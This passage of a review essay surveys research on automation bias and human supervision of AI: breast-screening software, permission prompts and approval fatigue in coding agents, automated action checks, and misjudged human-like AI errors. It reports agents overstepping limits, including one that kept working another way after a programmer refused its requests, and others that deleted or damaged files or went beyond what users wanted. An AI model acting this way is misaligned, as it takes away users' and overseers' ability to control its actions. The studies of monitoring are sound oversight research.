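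Suspicion of machines can also be useful. Many screening programs have two people read each breast X-ray, one after the other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined the effect of replacing the first reader with an AI system. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI as when it came from a person. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI than with a human first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0, because the AI raised more false alarms.

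*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against the idea that doctors simply copy whatever a chatbot writes, but it doesn't show what they would do with an assessment that was badly wrong.

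The same people can follow a machine too much and too little. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the recommendations were 90 percent accurate but the participants' answers were only 81 percent accurate, so they must have rejected at least one in eleven of the correct recommendations. In the fourth block, every recommendation was wrong, and they accepted 42 percent of them. Telling these participants to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have reduced one error and increased the other, so they needed a better way to tell when it was right.

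Checking a machine's output is easier for some tasks than for others. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that image-reading software helps because it points to a particular spot, which a doctor can inspect in seconds. Checking a language model's diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the contrast between the disappointing GPT-4 trial and the results from breast screening.

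### Better averages and missed failures

The strongest evidence for AI advice comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each examination for risk, so most examinations needed only one radiologist.

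*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. They caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent under standard reading, and were equally good at clearing healthy women. Cancers that came to light between screenings, some of which radiologists might have caught earlier, were slightly rarer with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

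A British study helps reconcile these results with the experiments on wrong advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined a set of X-rays unaided, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software. These were omission errors, since the readers had found many of the same cancers without the software.

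Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less at the cancers the software had missed. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the right place and decided that an unmarked spot was harmless, although averages can't show what happened in any one case.

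The same readers resisted false alarms. On healthy women's X-rays that the software had wrongly marked, they gave the correct all-clear 39 percent of the time with the software and 21 percent without it. In one such case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts' scores were 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The software's wrong advice therefore did harm when it showed no prompt, rather than when it marked something readers could inspect.

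In a separate eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right areas, but any cancer it fails to mark is in the part that gets less attention. Similarly, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer aids made people less likely to miss rare targets, but inaccurate ones led them to miss more cancers.

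To see how the gain can hide the loss, suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and the software flags 900 of them. The figures below for the 100 unflagged cancers use the British sensitivities, and the other figures are chosen to give totals close to those in the Swedish trial.

| Cancers | Number | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 900 | 669 | 765 |
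| Not flagged | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 804 |

With the software, radiologists find 64 more cancers in total, despite missing 32 they would have found alone. At these rates, the software would do more harm than good only if it missed more than a quarter of all cancers. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in the British test set because the researchers had deliberately included many cases it got wrong. Experiments on wrong advice measure the second row of the table, and trials of working software measure the third.

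If a faulty update stopped the software from flagging anything, and radiologists kept treating the absence of a flag as they had before, they would find about 390 of the 1,000 cancers. Without the software, they would have found 740.

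## How people supervise AI agents

Unlike breast-screening software, which marks an X-ray and leaves the decision to a radiologist, an AI agent makes most of the small decisions itself and acts on them. Its supervisor therefore has to choose which ones to look at. Most of the evidence on how people choose comes from programmers, who were the first large group to use agents.

### What a supervisor sees and can do

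The user of a coding agent describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each one set off about ten actions on average. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

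The user has several chances to catch an agent's mistake. The agent may present a plan for approval before it starts. While it works, it may stop at a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action such as running a command, and the user can interrupt it at any time. Afterward, the user can read the changed code or test it. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

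Permission prompts can be hard to judge even when people read them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Because every report involved damage, these counts don't show how often either situation leads to harm.

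A prompt also shows only the next step, which may be harmful only because of earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the invoices.

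In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what people need to see in such cases. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
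| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

As the prompts became more informative, people refused more requests, but the increase was much larger for unsafe requests than for safe ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity, or d′) rose from about 1.3 with the shortest prompt to about 1.8 with the fullest, so they were not just refusing more often. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the further gain from reorganizing them could be due to chance.

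Better decisions took about twice as long. At 100 prompts a day, a person would spend about 27 minutes on the shortest version and about 55 on the fullest.

### Approval fatigue

Developers call it "approval fatigue" when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

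A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 5 prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5 percent of the prompts. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. But users may want to change a plan for many reasons and rarely have a reason to reject a command to run the tests, so they could read both equally carefully and still reject plans far more often.

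Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

People also admit to reading permission requests less carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with prompts over time, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring." But most respondents said they checked more closely when a request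 would let the agent write or delete something, or gain wider access to the computer. Respondents probably overstate how carefully they check, since 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully.

### One dangerous command

To measure what people actually do, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

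Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so combining the two would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This could be a vigilance decrement, or the testers may have learned from a long run of harmless prompts that reading them was a waste of time. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included a larger share of testers who clicked through prompts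 quickly, because they were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

The 13.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how developers behave at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some testers may have approved the command because they thought it could do no damage. Anthropic also chose what to report, and published the result in an announcement defending a change to its product.

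The most important omission is how often the testers and the automated check stopped harmless commands, since a hit rate means little on its own. In an earlier Anthropic test, a version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions requested by employees' agents. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic conceded that the check was arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

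The August announcement compares manual approval with the automated check in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This difference is hard to interpret because people chose which mode to use and may have used them for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk in either mode.

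Even with these gaps, the automated check was probably much better than the testers at recognizing the planted commands. If its false-alarm rate was anywhere near 0.4 percent, it can't have caught 89 percent just by blocking a great deal. We can't tell from the study how well an attentive developer would have done.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. On October 22 the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Gomes and McPeak, announcing a similar automated review feature for the coding tool Cursor, also argued that people stop reading carefully after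 enough repeated prompts.

### When people do refuse

People refuse far more often in some other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. Most of them allowed one unrequested action that was harmless, a phone call to the airport, and they blocked 68 percent of the rest.

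Yan's participants also had nothing at stake, and neither did those in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who refused 45 percent of unsafe requests when shown the shortest prompt. Low stakes therefore can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers refused so few. The low-prevalence effect is one likely reason, since bad requests made up 39 and 50 percent of the total in the two smaller experiments, while each tester saw only one among many harmless prompts. The testers also had coding to do, whereas participants in the smaller experiments only had to judge requests. Having other work also reduced detection in the complacency experiments of 1993.

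Yan found no sign that people were more careful when they saw fewer prompts, as they should be if too many prompts wear them out. For a second group, a language model approved the routine actions, which left 10 prompts, including all 7 for unrequested actions. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could always allow such actions, never allow them, or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who saw every prompt. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the rules determined which actions each person saw and Yan did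 not assign everyone in this group at random. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

These results suggest that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to restore attention. They are weaker evidence about fatigue over a working day, since 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

### What does auto-approval show?

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users, where a turn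 is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The rise in auto-approval looks like complacency, similar to that of drivers who grew less attentive over a month with a partly automated car. On this view, the interruptions are not very reassuring. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figures and wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." Even at their higher rate of interruption, these users let the agent finish about 91 percent of turns.

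Anthropic instead sees a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Under the cost rule, that could be a sensible use of limited attention.

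The rise in interruptions supports this view less strongly than it first appears to, because longer turns give people more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's June study found that an instruction from a novice at a task led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert about 12. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with Claude Code, a rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because skill at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool.

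Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. Anthropic found that people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they already had what they needed. The company mentions other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

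Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress too, and the higher success rate supports that. But if both more and fewer interventions can be good news, the number of interventions doesn't measure how well people are watching.

Other measurements could separate the two explanations.

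| Measurement | If people are becoming careless | If they are watching more selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that users stop | Falls with experience | Holds steady or rises |
| Timing of interruptions | Unrelated to risk | Concentrated on risky steps |
| Delay between a mistake and the interruption | Grows | Shrinks |

The most important measure is the share of harmful actions that people stop, but to calculate it researchers need to know how many harmful actions there were, including those nobody noticed. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in real work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and follow the same users for months. Comparing new users with experienced ones isn't enough, because people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The auto-approval rate has also become less informative since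 August, when running without prompts became the default for many users.

A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the more worrying explanation. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve requests without close review more often, and there was no measurable connection between the freedom they gave and their use of safeguards. If they were watching more selectively, they might have looked harder at the requests they still received, or used more safeguards.

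Developers who knew about the risks did not report being more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but a difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on developers describing their own habits, and the volunteers may not be typical of developers.

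In the same survey, over half of developers said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor approach (54 percent) or changed more than they asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. Anthropic similarly found that users often reject plans but rarely reject individual actions. People seem to pay more attention to the agent's overall approach than to each command.

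This is reasonable for most programming, where a wrong approach can waste hours and most actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8 percent of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. But a command can delete a database in a second, before anyone can interrupt it. The two explanations could therefore both be partly right. People may be getting better at steering an agent while becoming less likely to stop a sudden, serious mistake.

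Anthropic's June study provides some evidence that experts steer agents better. Sessions whose users seemed expert in the task were about twice as likely as novices' sessions to end in verified success, even though the agent did more work per instruction for experts. However, Anthropic counted passing tests as verification, and tests can miss silent failures.

### Code that only looks right

Developers who don't follow every action may rely on checking the finished work. The evidence on how carefully they do so is mixed. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which developers accepted partly AI-written changes faster than purely human ones and left fewer comments on them. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of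 the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with that code. Careful reviewers were also about as likely as others to approve actions without a close look (61 and 67 percent).

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's finished code is wrong. Each of their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, visibly broken in another and silently flawed in the third. The visibly broken code failed automatic checks and had a comment explaining the problem, while the silently flawed code passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that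 the code met every requirement.

One silent flaw was that a program totaling a gym member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not have revealed the error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws for which the researchers had results (39 percent). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the flaw. They fixed the flaw in 26 of these cases, recognized it but failed to fix it in 4, and didn't recognize what the evidence meant in 5. They fixed 2 more flaws in other ways.

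People seldom knew they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the flaw and 5.8 when they didn't, although finding and fixing a flaw takes time. More skilled programmers did better, with success rates of 17 percent for beginners, 39 percent for intermediates and 57 percent for advanced programmers, though there were only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

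The study also examined whether a visible failure makes people check more carefully. When the silently flawed task came right after the visibly broken one, participants fixed 12 of 24 flaws (50 percent). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1 percent). This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which a failure makes people check more for a while. If one correct task is really enough to undo the effect, a supervisor's caution after a failure would rarely last until the next failure.

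The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from just six people. The flaws also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants who met the silent flaw before the visible failure in a round fixed it about 39 percent of the time. If caution had simply worn off, the group with a correct task in between should have fallen to about that rate, not to 9 percent. Chance or differences between the people probably explain part of the gap.

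The published figures are also inconsistent by one success. The two groups' results, 12 of 24 and 1 of 11, add up to 13 of 35, or 37 percent, but the paper gives the overall rate after a visible failure as 40 percent, which would be 14 of 35. If the missing success belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent, and the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant in a simple test. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

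Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent flaws in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. They checked no more often, but their checks were more likely to expose the flaw, and they more often understood what they saw. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Programmers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, and a silent flaw in one task out of three gives people more reason to look than they would normally have. Seeing their earlier failures barely affected participants' confidence in their work, which averaged 4.17 out of 5 on the silently flawed tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

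## How human-like behavior changes what people expect of an AI

A supervisor who can't check everything an agent does has to guess where it is likely to go wrong. The obvious guide is experience with other people. Someone who struggles with long division will probably struggle with calculus, and a colleague who handles a hard case well can usually handle an easy one. Whether such guesses work for an AI depends on the ways in which it resembles a person.

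### Four meanings of "human-like"

Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 30 technology workers for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025). The workers had several competing ideas of what "humanlike" means. Four meanings matter for supervision.

| Term | What is human-like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface human-likeness | The presentation | A chatbot has a name, a voice or a chatty manner |
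| Human-like errors | The cases the system gets wrong | A program misjudges the same faces that people misjudge |
| Human-like representations | The way the system groups things internally | An image model places a lizard nearer to a dog than to a leaf |
| Predictable-looking conduct | The way the system goes about a task | An autopilot lands a spacecraft the way a human player would |

A system can be human-like in some ways and not in others. A chatbot with a friendly name, for example, may fail at something no person would get wrong. People can also predict a system that doesn't resemble a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people know exactly what to expect of it.

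Díaz and colleagues also distinguish human-like design from anthropomorphism, people's habit of attributing human traits to things. For example, people see happy or sad faces in car headlights that nobody designed to look like faces. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues had 306 people judge translations in a plain-text interface with no face, voice or persona. For simple stories, people gave higher ratings to translations that kept more of the original, and credited the system behind them with more human-like understanding and planning. So removing a chatbot's name and voice may not stop people from thinking of it as a kind of person.

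### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. In their model, people judging an AI's results assume it has a single level of ability, as they might assume of a student taking a math test. A strong student might solve 99 percent of easy problems and 80 percent of hard ones, and a weak student 80 and 20 percent. The weak student is then 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only 4 times as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is the stronger sign of low ability. By the same reasoning, solving a hard problem is a stronger sign of high ability than solving an easy one.

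This reasoning works for students because they mostly agree on which problems are hard. To apply it to an AI, people also need to know what is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they fill the gap with what they know about people:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose 70 percent of people fail a certain kind of problem and the AI fails it 20 percent of the time. If difficulty is measured by failure rates, someone with a λ of 0.5 would treat the problem as if the AI failed it 45 percent of the time.

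The researchers tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They gave all the problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, and later that year measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

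The researchers then asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems. Participants estimated about 90 percent for the easiest problems and 65 percent for the hardest. Their estimates were too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85 percent for the easiest problems to 30 percent for the hardest.

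As problems got harder, participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their estimates for people. They also thought ChatGPT was better at math than people are, which could explain the gap, since difficulty matters less to a strong student. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants most optimistic about human performance, the two sets of estimates fell almost equally steeply. This suggests that people saw ChatGPT as something like a very good student, rather than projecting human difficulty onto it only in part.

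Participants also judged ChatGPT's results as they would a student's. Their confidence in it rose more when they saw it solve a problem that people find hard, and fell more when they saw it fail at one that people find easy. ChatGPT's actual record gave no reason to treat hard and easy problems differently.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably solve nearly all of these problems. But the finding is about people, and it will matter wherever the tasks an AI finds hard differ from the ones people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, so how hard a task is for people may be their best guide to how well the AI will do it, until they have seen enough of its results.

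### Morgan and the black box

Projection also affects which jobs people give to an AI. If the AI does better than people on hard problems, a person who fully projects will conclude that it has more ability than people, and so must also do better on easy problems. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person will never settle on using the AI for only one kind of problem, even if that would be best, and will instead use it for everything or for nothing.

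The researchers expected a human-like presentation to encourage this mistake. For one group, they named the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo, displayed its sample answers as if it were typing, and described its actions in the active voice. For the other group, they called it a "black box" and removed every reference to a human being. In both groups, the AI solved 66 percent of problems, whether easy or hard, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people.

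Each participant assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to the AI or to a person and saw whether the choice succeeded. They then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. With Morgan, 34 percent gave all of these problems to the AI, compared with 15 percent with the black box. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55 percent) than with the black box (73 percent).

The effect on performance was small. Someone who gave every problem to the AI could expect 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 if people did every problem. The groups were also small, with 59 and 58 participants. In an earlier round with 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share who chose the best policy was no higher. The researchers concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so in the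 second round they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school."

It is also unclear which presentation caused the difference in over-adoption. The researchers changed several features at once, and "black box" implies that people don't know what is inside, so it isn't a neutral description. It lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The difference may have come as much from "black box" acting as a warning and making people more careful as from the name making them less careful.

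### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a test outside the laboratory using Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are usually sound answers to a different question. For example, one user asked which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where in the car to install the seat and about the best brand of baby food are equally useless, but the baby food answer is much stranger because a person would be less likely to misread the question that way.

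The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, the users asked the same thing and parents rated the two answers equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw unreasonable ones.

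Both kinds of mistake lowered people's opinion of Dewey, but unreasonable mistakes reduced their estimate of its accuracy 80 percent more than reasonable ones did, and their trust in it 75 percent more. Of those who saw unreasonable mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) used Dewey within three weeks, so the evidence on actual use is limited. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the difference in trust did not reflect a difference in accuracy.

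Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result in their April 2026 study but didn't find one. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents but could have missed a smaller one.

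These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they first appear to. The easy diagrams had as few as three boxes and the hard ones as many as seven, a much smaller contrast than between grade-school arithmetic and high-school math. Both patterns of error were easy to notice, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern if they can see it. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams, even though their bids barely changed. So people may judge a tool by human standards and still not act on that judgment when money is at stake.

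An exploratory analysis suggested that errors on easy diagrams mattered more to people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. If so, projection could fade as people learn what AI systems are like. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024, when most people had less experience with chatbots than they do now.

### Taking advice from machines with human-like errors

People may be more willing to listen to a machine that makes the same mistakes they do, but such a machine seems a poor source of advice because it will be wrong just when they need help. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested both possibilities with 901 participants.

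To find out which questions people found hard, the researchers first had 305 people answer 50 questions in one of three areas. The questions asked whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. The researchers then created machine advice by changing some of the correct answers. The human-like aids were wrong on the questions people most often got wrong, the anti-human-like aids on those people most often got right, and a third set on random questions. Within each area, the three kinds of aid were equally accurate, at either the level of a human majority vote (60 to 76 percent) or 84 percent.

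The other 596 participants answered each question, saw the machine's advice and could then change their answer. For the first 25 questions, they learned whether they or the machine had been right. They got no feedback on the last 25 but earned money for correct answers.

People rated the human-like aids as 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, although the two were equally accurate. On five-point scales, they also rated the human-like aids 0.4 points higher for usefulness and 0.6 points higher for predictability. Compared with the aids that erred at random, the human-like aids were rated clearly higher only for predictability. The differences in perceived accuracy and usefulness therefore arose mainly because people marked down aids that failed on easy questions.

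| Type of errors | Machine disagreed with the person's first answer | Person then switched to the machine's answer | Switches as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 11% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| Anti-human-like | 57% | 26% | 15% |

People were much more likely to change their answers when a human-like aid disagreed with them than when an anti-human-like aid did. But the human-like aid disagreed with them less than half as often, so people changed more answers overall with the anti-human-like aid.

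Final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti-human-like aids, though the difference was barely significant. These aids could correct people where they most needed help, but people rejected much of that help. When either the person or the machine had answered a question correctly, people with human-like aids ended up with the right answer more often.

People were also more likely to follow wrong advice when it came from a human-like aid. The study's regression estimates imply that people who started with the right answer gave it up about 34 percent of the time when a human-like aid disagreed, compared with 12 percent for an anti-human-like aid. When the person was wrong and the aid was right, people switched about 47 percent of the time with the human-like aid and 36 percent with the anti-human-like one.

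Trust in the machine may not explain all of this. A human-like aid gives wrong advice only on questions that most people find hard, so even someone who started with the right answer was probably unsure of it. When an anti-human-like aid gives wrong advice, most people can see that it is wrong. The study adjusted for people changing their minds more on some questions than on others, but not for how plausible the machine's answer looked on each one. Either way, human-like errors are harder to catch because they occur where people's own judgment is weakest.

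### Feeling able to predict a machine

Participants in that study said human-like aids were more predictable, but the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict what the aids would do. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) ran such a test with a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers trained an AI to play and adjusted the game so that the AI succeeded about as often as people did. People usually steadied the craft above the target and then descended, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground toward the center.

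The participants, 119 students, played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each recorded landing and predicted whether it would succeed, earning money for correct predictions. They could have predicted half of the landings correctly by guessing. Only one of the two groups knew whether a person or the AI was flying.

| Participants | Landing | AI outcomes predicted correctly | Human outcomes predicted correctly |
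|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was flying | Successful | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Knew who was flying | Failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Did not know | Successful | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Did not know | Failed | 57.5% | 66.2% |

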